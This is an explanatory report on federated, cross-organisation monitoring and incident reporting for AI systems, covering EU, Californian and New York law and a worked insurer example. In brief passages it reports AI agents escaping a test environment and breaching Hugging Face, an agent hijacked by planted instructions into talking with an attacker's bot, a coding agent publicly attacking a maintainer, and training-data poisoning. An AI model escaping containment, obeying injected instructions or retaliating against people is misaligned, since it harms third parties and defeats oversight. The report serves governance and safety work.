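# Federated monitoring of AI systems across organisations and jurisdictions: what coordination problems it solves and what it leaves open

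## What federated monitoring is and which problems it addresses

Federated monitoring of AI systems lets separate organisations keep their own data and authority but combine selected findings under agreed rules. It is a response to the way firms now supply AI. One company may train a model, a second run it on its servers and a third build it into a product, while the people who rely on the output work for a fourth organisation in another country. Each organisation can monitor only its own part of this chain.

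In an Australian case from 2025, for example, OpenAI made the AI models, Microsoft hosted them, the consultancy Deloitte built them into a product, and a government department relied on the result. The employment department had hired Deloitte to review the IT system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, a welfare scheme that automatically penalises jobseekers. Before delivering the final report, Deloitte staff used ChatGPT and an in-house platform, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of a court case and complete the citations. MyAssist uses OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Deloitte described its use of the tools in a September 2025 letter, which Australia's Department of Finance (2025) released under freedom-of-information law.

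The report, dated 4 July 2025, cited works that do not exist. Deloitte's reviewers had corrected some errors in the AI output and missed others. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations saw the finished document but no prompts, because Deloitte keeps MyAssist's prompts and responses confidential inside a private cloud. A welfare academic noticed the errors and contacted a newspaper, according to correspondence from the department. The newspaper's enquiry reached Deloitte on 22 August, seven weeks after the report's date. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* says that Deloitte then traced the false citations to the AI tools, found further errors, and was set to give the government a partial refund.

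The damage was modest, but the case shows how the information needed to explain a fault can be split between parties. Deloitte held the prompts but did not know that anything had gone wrong until the newspaper called, and the academic who had seen the errors had no access to the prompts. Deloitte could connect the errors to the prompts because it had both built the tool and used it. If a separate company had built MyAssist, the two firms would have had to cooperate to do this. In its letter, Deloitte describes telling the department about the cause but does not mention notifying OpenAI or Microsoft, the two companies best placed to find out whether other customers had the same problem.

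### The term and its alternatives

Under a federated arrangement, Deloitte would still have kept its prompts, OpenAI its training records, and the department its files. An agreement would have specified which findings each of them shared, with whom and for what use. One such finding might have been the number of invented citations each model version produced.

Monitoring by a single firm is simpler than federated monitoring because the firm needs nobody's consent, can read its own logs in full and can switch off its own system. However, it can't see what happens at other firms. Another alternative is a central monitor, usually a public authority, to which everyone sends reports or raw data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for a system of this type, in which developers and users report harmful events to government, as they do for medical complications and equipment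 malfunctions. A central monitor can compare cases that no firm could compare alone, but it has to obtain the data first. Users expect their prompts to stay private, firms guard figures that would reveal market gaps to competitors, and attackers could learn from a store of incident reports. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) list all of these among the obstacles that governments face in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*.

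The term "federated monitoring" has no settled legal meaning, and writers use several names for overlapping ideas, including "interconnected" and "population-level" monitoring. An organisation that uses the term in a contract therefore has to specify what each party keeps and what it hands over. Federated monitoring is also easily confused with federated learning, a way of training models in which each participant trains a copy of a model on its own data and sends the parameter changes to a coordinator, which merges them. Both approaches leave raw data where they are, but federated monitoring produces knowledge about systems already in use rather than a trained model.

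### The 2024 proposal and the roles it describes

Stein and colleagues wrote a position paper, with no experiment of their own, to argue that governments should take an active part in interconnected monitoring after deployment. By this they meant linking different kinds of information about AI in use, and then linking that information to specific measures against risk. They distinguished three kinds:

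- model integration and usage information, such as which industries use a model and how heavily;
- application usage information, such as what people ask a product to do;
- impact and incident information, which covers effects on society, harmful events and near misses.

Hosts usually hold the first kind and application builders the second. For the third, an investigator may need incident reports, surveys of affected people or economic statistics. The argument for joining the three rests on cases such as recruitment. Usage data might reveal that employers across many companies screen CVs with the same few systems, so a bias in one system could turn the same applicants away everywhere. No single employer could detect this from its own hiring records. Population-level monitoring means looking for such patterns across many organisations.

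The supply chain the paper describes also makes a fixed list of duties hard to write. A developer, which EU law calls the model's provider, trains a model and releases it or offers access to it. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work or services. One company can fill several roles, as OpenAI does when it develops, hosts and sells ChatGPT. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numerical parameters needed to run it), small hosts can run the model on private hardware, which makes usage data hard to collect at scale. Regulators are the public authorities that enforce legal duties, and auditors are outside bodies that assess a developer's claims, systems or practices.

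An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm or crossed a boundary set for it. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Legal definitions are narrower, and they differ. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act requires actual harm. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also accepts events that nearly caused harm.

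### Sharing, reporting and response

Organisations that monitor AI systems together need to know what kind of message they are sending. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often treat as one. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

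| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing | After an event, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from a firm to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Basis | Usually voluntary | Usually a legal duty | Mainly the affected firm's own procedures |

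In the Australian case, Deloitte's correction of its report was a response. Its letter to the Department of Finance resembled incident reporting, though under a contract rather than a statute. Part of the letter concerned whether the matter was a "Significant Event", which the contract obliged Deloitte to report. Deloitte thought the errors did not have the material adverse impact described in the contract. In the letter, Deloitte did not mention sharing lessons with other users of the same models.

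Confusing the activities causes practical problems. The Forum argues that firms will contribute less to a sharing forum if their contributions can trigger a reporting obligation, so it prefers voluntary channels for near misses. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026 from a research organisation, instead recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses, with pilot schemes that protect firms which report early and candidly. The disagreement is about whether firms would disclose their most embarrassing near misses without being required to. The Forum represents the companies that would have to report, which is a reason for caution about its preference, but its point about deterrence applies to any scheme that penalises people for what it asks them to disclose.

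### Three governance tiers

How far organisations can monitor together also depends on the governance that already binds them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a Gradient Institute report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, addresses this question for AI agents. In these systems, a language model plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the outcome and repeats. The report sorts deployments into tiers according to the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

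Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, sets the rules alone and can inspect everything, as in a company's internal pipeline for processing claims. Under federated governance, several organisations place agents in a shared environment under common rules, which are either negotiated by the participants or set by a mediating party such as a marketplace. Each organisation controls its own agents and has no direct power over the others. In a 2025 trial of such cooperation run by Swift, the interbank messaging network, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. In open environments, agents interact with unknown counterparties on public infrastructure, and no central authority governs both sides, so an operator has to verify each counterparty or treat it as hostile.

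Federated monitoring fits the middle tier best. An agreement can require members to report incidents to one another, and shared infrastructure can combine their data into measures that no member could compute alone. A single organisation does not need such an agreement to monitor its own agents, and in an open environment there may be nobody to sign one. However, a deployment can move from a governed environment to an open one without anyone deciding that it should. For example, Zenity Labs, a security research group, planted instructions that caused an agent to open a new chat channel and take messages from an attacker's bot.

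The tiers describe agents that interact, but few organisations had built such systems by mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in insurance, finance, online retail and other sectors, and found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare. The supply chain behind MyAssist crossed organisational boundaries without any agents communicating with each other. Federated monitoring is therefore useful beyond the middle tier, and its typical case today is a single model used in many separate products.

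### Five coordination problems

Organisations have reason to monitor AI systems jointly because of five problems. Each organisation sees only part of what happens, different organisations rediscover the same failures, they have an incentive to withhold information, their records cannot be combined, and their duties stop at jurisdictional borders.

The problem in the Australian case is partial visibility. Sidhu and colleagues observe that signs of an incident may lie with partner companies, cloud providers and the builders of downstream applications, and no single actor sees them all. Automated monitoring leaves gaps even within one service. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. That analysis covered faults in running services, so the figure is only a rough guide to harms to outsiders,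 which a provider's monitors are less likely to catch.

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined cases from the AI Incident Database between 2020 and 2026. In 77.1% of them, they found no evidence of the monitoring after market release that the EU AI Act requires. By their coding, compliance with the Act was 87.5% among incidents that internal monitoring detected and 5.3% among those that outsiders detected. A firm that detects its own incident has already shown that it monitors, so the two measures overlap and the contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. The database also relies on public sources, which may not cover a firm's internal checks, and the earliest cases predate the Act.

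When people discover the same fault separately, they waste effort and their findings are hard to combine. OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper, for example, sometimes invents text that nobody spoke. *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) gathers accounts from several people who had run into this fault in their own work. A University of Michigan researcher found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected. An engineer found it in about half of more than 100 hours of transcriptions, and a developer in nearly every one of 26,000 transcripts. Computer scientists counted 187 inventions in more than 13,000 clear audio snippets, or about 1.4 per hundred. Nobody can combine these numbers into a single rate, because the units, the recordings and probably the definitions differ. With a common format for findings,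 later users would have known what earlier ones had found, and the combined findings might have shown which conditions made the fault worse.

A firm that discloses a failure may also suffer for it. The Frontier Model Forum says that fears of regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage and legal liability discourage sharing. Promising confidentiality reduces those fears, but Stein and colleagues note that commercial activity and public safety can conflict where governments have offered full confidentiality for monitoring after market release. Some withholding is also legitimate. Deloitte's private cloud protected client information, and a detailed account of a working attack can help the next attacker. Rules for sharing have to allow for these reasons without letting firms withhold information merely to avoid embarrassment.

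Investigators need to join records from different organisations to establish which system acted and which organisation was responsible for it. When agents from two companies interact, each company logs only its own side. Without a shared way to identify agents and match entries, an investigator has two incomplete accounts. Reid and colleagues propose a common identity system and signed log segments to solve this. Sometimes one of the records no longer exists. Nabla, which built a medical transcription tool on Whisper, told Burke and Schellmann that it erased the original audio for "data safety reasons". More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had begun using the tool, which by Nabla's count had been used for 7 million medical visits. Clinicians had to edit and approve the notes. Deleting the audio protected patients' privacy, but it meant that nobody could check a disputed transcript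 against the recording. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists the balance between traceability and privacy as a matter for research.

Finally, legal duties apply only within a jurisdiction, even when a model operates across several. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Californian officials said the event fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI, but OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. Even so, the EU notification did not require an independent external investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. Regulators elsewhere could therefore still depend on the companies involved to disclose incidents voluntarily.

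### What organisations have built since 2024

Parts of the 2024 proposal now exist. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete safety improvements, but does not identify any in its brief. The EU and California require developers to report certain incidents, and New York has adopted California's definition for its own law. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework for incident reports in 2025 and runs a monitor that collects cases from the news media.

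Most of these arrangements handle a single kind of information. None routinely connects a host's usage figures with reports of harm, which was Stein and colleagues' central suggestion. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of AI near misses, although older high-risk industries have such systems. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, modelled on those in other sectors. It also suggests smaller projects, such as a curated set of incident data, that could start before the centre exists.

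Several further bodies are still being planned. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a safety standards organisation, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed that interested countries start a small reporting pilot with common incident categories and secure exchange. He argued that near misses offer valuable lessons even when there is no existing duty to report them, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Governments and seven companies backed better incident reporting in Paris on 9 November, but the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or system of sanctions, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted.

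## Dividing monitoring duties among developers, deployers and regulators

Organisations that monitor an AI system together have to agree who watches for what. The obvious way to divide the work is by role, so that the developer looks after the model and the deployer looks after its use, but this misses any warning sign that falls between the two. A safer procedure starts from the signals, meaning the observable facts that would reveal a problem, and assigns them one at a time:

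1. List the signals that matter for this system.
2. For each signal, find out who can observe it without asking anyone else for data.
3. Find out who can act on it, for example by blocking a payment, correcting a decision or changing the model.
4. Check who has a legal duty to look for it or report it.
5. Look for signals with no owner, and assign each of them to a named party by contract.

A signal has no owner if nobody has a duty to look for it. In practice, it also has no owner if the party with the duty cannot observe it, or if the party that observes it can neither act nor tell someone who can. Starting with the law is a quicker way to identify signals, but it finds only those that legislators thought of.

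### An insurer's claims assistant

Suppose a home insurer in an EU country uses an AI assistant for water-damage claims. The assistant reads the claimant's description, looks up the policy and drafts a decision for an employee to approve. It can also request small payments through the insurer's accounts software. A software vendor built the assistant and sells it to ten insurers. The assistant uses a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task and which firms build into many products. The vendor accesses the model through another company's cloud service.

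The table shows what each party can observe and, in some cases, what it can do. The exact answers depend on the contracts.

| Signal | Model developer | Cloud host | Software vendor | Insurer | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Reads them only if the hosting terms allow it | Processes them and may filter abuse | Reads customers' logs if contracts allow it | Reads its own | Can demand records in an investigation |
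| Tool actions, such as payments | May see the model's request but not the result | May see the model's request but not the result | Sees each request and can block it | Sees the payment and can try to reverse it | Can demand records in an investigation |
| Model changes | Knows first and can undo them | Knows which version it serves | Relies on notices, but can test a new version before using it | Relies on the vendor | Can ask the developer for documentation |
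| User complaints | Rarely receives them | Receives reports of service faults | Receives what insurers forward | Receives most of them and can correct a claim | Receives those that claimants escalate |
| Downstream harm | Learns of it from others | Learns of it from others | Can compare insurers if they share results | Finds wrongly refused claims if it checks | Can compare the whole market if it collects the data |

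Some of these signals are easy to assign. The vendor's software carries out each tool action, so the vendor should check payment requests against the limit. The insurer should check that the money went to the right person. A gradual change in the assistant's decisions is harder to assign because the evidence for it is spread across several rows of the table.

An update to the developer's model could lead the assistant to treat slow leaks as wear and tear, which the policy excludes. Suppose the insurer receives 2,000 water claims a month and its refusals rise from 160 (8%) to 220 (11%). If one refused claimant in twenty complains, monthly complaints rise from 8 to 11. A monthly count that averages 8 has a standard deviation of about 2.8, so the complaints team would see nothing unusual. Across ten insurers of the same size, complaints would rise from 80 to 110, an increase of more than three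 standard deviations. The vendor could notice this only if the insurers sent it their counts, and it would need the date of the model update to explain the rise.

Even a single insurer would notice the problem sooner from its refusal rate than from complaints, but it might attribute the increase to a different mix of claims. The parties therefore need the refusal rate for each version of the model, which none of the five would normally produce. A contract could make the vendor responsible for tracking it. The developer would announce updates in advance, the vendor would record the model version beside every draft decision, and each insurer would send the vendor monthly counts of refusals, complaints and overturned decisions. If the rate changed, the vendor could return to the earlier version for as long as the cloud host offered it, and the insurers could reopen the affected claims.

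### What people notice and monitors miss

Evidence from running services suggests that monitoring software misses many problems, particularly when a model gives a bad answer without any technical fault. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024, covering hundreds of thousands of incidents linked to generative AI services, such as Azure OpenAI, and the same number from other cloud services. People reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, the figure Sidhu and colleagues cite, compared with 13.7% of the others. The 38.3% includes reports from Microsoft's own engineers as well as customers, so it does not show how often outsiders found a fault first.

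Several things explain the difference. At the time, 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview. Many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. They were also less varied, with 25.9 distinct monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74.4 elsewhere. In generative AI services, 11.0% of the incidents that monitors reported were false alarms, compared with 6.6% of those that people reported, so adding more sensitive monitors would have meant more false alarms.

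Chen and colleagues also classified a smaller set of high-severity incidents by hand. In 14.5% of these, the service replied without an error, but the reply was poor or a content filter had failed. Users often reported these cases. A monitor that checks only speed and error rates would also miss a wrongly refused insurance claim. Most of the other incidents were slow services or failed deployments.

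Reports from people also took longer to reach the right team. Staff reassigned 14.3% of the incidents that people reported, compared with 9.3% of those that monitors reported, partly because a monitor's ticket names the failing service. These reassignments happened within one company that used a single ticketing system. In the insurer's case, a complaint might have to pass through four companies, so a contract should specify who decides where it goes. The study covers one provider and ends before firms began to use AI agents widely. Its percentages may be out of date, but fluent wrong answers are probably still hard to spot.

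*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), examines the problem across the industry. The team reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 people from a NIST consortium. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements into themes. Staff took notes instead of recording the sessions, and the experts at the smaller workshops came by invitation. The report is therefore a good guide to which problems practitioners raise, but it cannot show how common each one is.

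The report divides monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service runs reliably, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with rules, and what its large-scale effects are. The first and third matter most to the insurer. Rao and colleagues found no trusted standards for methods in any category. They also concluded that information sharing between organisations was immature, and that privacy promises to business customers were one of the obstacles. The report lists as open questions who should monitor, who should repair a fault and who could act on a finding, all of which participants raised.

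Participants were also cautious about user feedback for practical reasons, since people ignore pop-up surveys or only the dissatisfied answer them. The insurer in the example would do better to have an employee recheck a random sample of refusals, because most of its wrongly refused claimants never complain. The recheck would also produce a set of correct answers to compare with the system's output, which participants said they often lacked.

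### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns duties partly by role. It uses "provider" for both a model's developer and the firm that puts a finished AI system on the market. In the example, the model developer is the provider of the model, the vendor is the provider of the system and the insurer is the deployer. Article 2, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including developers based outside the EU.

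The table below lists the main monitoring duties after the July 2026 changes. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

| Role | Main monitoring duties | Start | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Keep technical documentation current and inform firms that build systems on the model (Article 53) | August 2025, or August 2027 for models already on the market | AI Office |
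| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | In addition, test the model, reduce systemic risks, and track and report serious incidents (Article 55) | As above | AI Office |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life (Article 72) and report serious incidents (Article 73) | December 2027 or August 2028 | Usually a national authority |
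| Deployer of a high-risk system | Monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell the provider about risks and serious incidents (Article 26) | December 2027 or August 2028 | Usually a national authority |

The Act presumes that a model may pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Whether a system is "high-risk" depends on how it is used rather than how powerful its model is. The category covers safety components of certain regulated products and sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

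This distinction matters for the insurer because Annex III mentions insurance only for risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover. A home insurer's claims assistant is therefore probably not high-risk, so neither the vendor's duty to collect performance data nor the insurer's duty to monitor would apply. The developer would still have to document its model, but would not have to find out whether insurers refuse valid claims. Other laws may protect the claimant, but the AI Act itself makes no one responsible for most of the signals in the first table, so the parties have to assign them by contract.

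The Act gives cloud hosts no role of their own, yet in the Microsoft study, infrastructure problems caused 27.2% of the high-severity incidents, more than any other category, and faulty processors sometimes made a model produce gibberish. Article 25 partly fills this gap for high-risk systems by requiring the system's provider and the suppliers of its components and services to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs.

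Even where a monitoring duty applies, neither Article 72 nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models specifies how to analyse the data that providers must collect, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They also warn that raw incident counts mix up how often harm occurs per use, how much people use the system, and how readily they report problems. A vendor that counted complaints but not claims could mistake business growth for a worsening product. Gauci (2026), in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, compares the Act with the NIST report and concludes that the legal duty to monitor has developed faster than the methods for doing it.

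### What the 2026 Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the delay to the high-risk rules as its most consequential change. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moves the date for the uses listed in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products back a year to 2 August 2028. The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and to the late setup of the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

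The recital on these dates refers only to the chapter with the classification rules, the technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. The articles on monitoring after release and on serious incidents are in a later chapter. But those articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among the delayed ones, so the monitoring and incident duties should in practice start on the new dates too.

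A provider that has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives providers a reason to launch early and to describe later changes as minor.

The Omnibus also rewrote Article 75, which divides supervision between the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office now has exclusive authority over most AI systems whose provider, or another company in its corporate group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities remain responsible for these systems in several areas, including regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice and certain systems that financial institutions provide. The AI Office also has exclusive authority over AI systems that are part of very large online platforms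 or search engines.

In the insurer's case, the vendor and the developer are separate companies, so the AI Office would supervise the developer, while national authorities would supervise the vendor and the insurer. If the developer sold a claims assistant directly, the AI Office would supervise the developer for both the model and the assistant. The insurer, which sees the assistant's results, would still answer to a national authority, because the new Article 75 extends the AI Office's authority to a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group.

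The AI Office also gained stronger powers to obtain evidence. It can inspect premises, order firms to explain their systems and give access to them, and require firms to keep relevant data. Providers of high-risk systems under its authority must report serious incidents to it, and it must promptly pass the information to the authority in the provider's home country. This answers part of an objection Mengesha and colleagues raised before the change, that incident reports go to different EU bodies with no mandate to consolidate them. But information the AI Office collects under its new powers may be used only to enforce the AI Act, so a report about a claims system could not simply be used as evidence in an insurance case.

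A smaller amendment affects how easily monitoring results can be combined. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for providers' monitoring plans. The Omnibus replaces it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin. Providers can now tailor their plans to their own organisations, but two providers may record the same failure in different ways.

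### California and New York

California and New York place their duties much higher up the supply chain. California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from 2027. According to Mengesha and colleagues, both laws cover only a handful of developers.

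Neither law would require the insurer or the software vendor to monitor anything. The model developer might have to report a critical safety incident, but the statutory definition concerns events such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. Thousands of wrongly refused claims would not qualify. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, so a deployer that noticed one could report it but would not have to.

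Placing the duty on developers makes more sense for the dangers that these laws address, because a developer is in the best position to notice that its model's weights have been stolen or that the model has deceived the people controlling it. The EU Act also places duties on deployers because it tries to protect jobseekers, borrowers and patients as well, and a developer may never see the harm done to them. California's approach would work poorly in those cases.

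### Where the division fails

A deployer may have a duty to monitor a system without knowing what has changed inside it. Participants in the NIST workshops described how hard it was to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and check whether they could monitor each new feature. Article 53 does not fully solve this, because it requires the developer to inform firms that build systems on its model, which in the example means the vendor. The insurer, one step further down, learns about a new model version only if its own contract requires notice.

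The developer has the opposite difficulty. According to Sidhu and colleagues, providers screen prompts and outputs with fast automated classifiers, run slower checks on flagged conversations, and review stored logs periodically. These methods can find requests for malware or abusive material, but they would all miss a polite letter that misreads an exclusion clause, because the developer has neither the full policy nor a surveyor's report on the leak. More generally, developers do not know how customers use their models unless deployers monitor this and share the results, according to a 2024 index of developers' transparency cited by Rao and colleagues.

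Modifications create a harder dispute because they can turn a deployer into a provider. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the insurer also sells health cover and starts using the assistant's assessments to set health premiums. It has written no code, but the new purpose is on the Annex III list. Once the high-risk rules apply, the insurer will have to run the monitoring programme the Act expects of a provider, with no access to the model and little knowledge of the vendor's software.

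Article 25 requires the original provider to help in such cases with information and technical access. The duty does not apply if the provider has clearly stated that its system may not be turned into a high-risk one. A vendor can therefore avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms, and the insurer should check for one before putting the product to a new use.

It is less clear who has modified a system when the developer updates its underlying model. Under the Act, a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the rules) and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. A vendor that planned for regular model updates can argue that a new version is not a substantial modification, but its customers may reply that the assistant now decides claims differently. The outcome of such a dispute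 could also determine whether an older system keeps its exemption from the new rules.

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. This threshold is easy to apply, but few firms that adapt a model for insurance work would come near it, even though a small amount of extra training can change a model's behaviour considerably. For monitoring purposes, the parties should instead agree on a set of past claims to run through every new version, and on how large a difference in the decisions requires a fresh assessment.

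### Developers or deployers

One argument for placing most monitoring duties on developers is that there are few of them. A developer can test a model once for thousands of customers, and one fix reaches all of them. Deployers would otherwise repeat the same work, often without the staff to do it well. Participants in the NIST workshops reported difficulty hiring people qualified to oversee monitoring, and a small insurer would find this harder than a large technology company. Regulators can also inspect a few developers more thoroughly than they can inspect every office that uses AI.

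Yet a developer with these duties would need to know much more about its customers. To judge whether a claim decision was right, it would have to collect prompts, policies and eventual outcomes, including claimants' personal details. Many deployers could not lawfully share this information, and most people would not want one company to hold it. The arrangement would also work poorly for models that customers run on their own hardware.

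Deployers already hold the relevant files, know what a correct decision looks like, and can stop using a system the same day. They also cause some of the problems. In the Microsoft study, customers' incorrect use of a service accounted for 14.1% of the high-severity incidents. A deployer with no duty to monitor would have less reason to use a system carefully or check its results. But one deployer may learn little from its own complaints, as in the example of the leaking pipes, and an insurer that finds a fault in the model cannot repair it.

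The disagreement depends largely on whether failures repeat across customers. The developer is better placed to deal with a fault that affects every customer, but it may never see one that arises from a poor fit between the model and a particular task. Since most products can fail in both ways, it is better to divide the duties by signal, so that whoever can observe a signal has to pass it on and whoever can correct the problem has to respond.

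On that basis, the largest share of monitoring in the insurer's case belongs to the software vendor, which tends to be overlooked when duties are divided between developers and deployers. The vendor can test new model versions, block tool actions and compare results across ten insurers. The product is probably not high-risk, so the EU Act would not require the vendor to do this, and the insurers would have to negotiate for the service and probably pay for it. One participant in the NIST workshops said that vendors need their customers' support to build monitoring features, and that customers otherwise have no incentive to pay for them.

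## Deciding which events must be reported

A reporting law sets a trigger, which describes the events an organisation must report to an authority, and a deadline for the first report. Its drafters must decide whether potential harm counts, how severe the harm must be, whether small events count together, whether the rule covers AI that a company uses only internally, and how soon the report is due. Parties to a contract face the same choices if the law doesn't cover their product. For example, the claims that the home insurer wrongly refused would probably fall outside all four sets of rules in the table below.

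### Current triggers and deadlines

In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act governs incident reporting for high-risk systems. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, a voluntary code of practice explains how developers who sign it will meet their duty under Article 55, and its safety and security chapter sets its own deadlines. Sidhu and colleagues describe what triggers reporting under Article 73, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

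| | Article 73, EU AI Act | EU code of practice | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| Start | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Triggers | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights | Death or injury resulting from tampering with or theft of model weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | California's definition |
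| Does an event count without harm? | Generally not | A cybersecurity breach may | Only deception | Only deception |
| First report | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
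| Recipient | National authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority | Department of Financial Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority |

New York's reporting duty applies regardless of the developer's revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The duty exempts academic institutions and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Secondary accounts of the New York and California laws disagree on details that could affect whether or when a developer has to report, so a compliance team should work from the enacted wording.

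### A test on ten incidents

To test such triggers, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote eight criteria and applied them to ten incidents. An assessor first checks whether AI contributed to the event and whether a rule excludes it, as some laws exclude military uses. Three kinds of event then go straight to escalation, even if nobody has been harmed: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control of an AI system.

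For other events, the assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause and, if there are any, assesses them as a group. The remaining criteria are the type and severity of harm, whether it spreads across borders, whether permanent damage in one country affects others, and whether a near miss reveals a weakness in other systems.

The possible outcomes are "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer help, and "discard" if no international response is necessary. A discarded incident might therefore still matter to a national regulator.

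Five incidents escalated: a cyber-espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code, sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and a network of websites that fed propaganda into AI training data. Two others produced alerts. In one, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes and obtained 1.5 million authentication tokens. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

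The three discarded cases were an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI, the Israeli military's AI targeting systems, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. In the shooting case, AI could have helped detect the danger but had no part in causing it.

Gomez and colleagues designed the criteria, selected the incidents and judged the results themselves. Nobody had independently decided which of the ten incidents deserved escalation, so an accuracy rate cannot be calculated. They based their criticism of the EU Act and SB 53 on reading the provisions, without applying them to the incidents.

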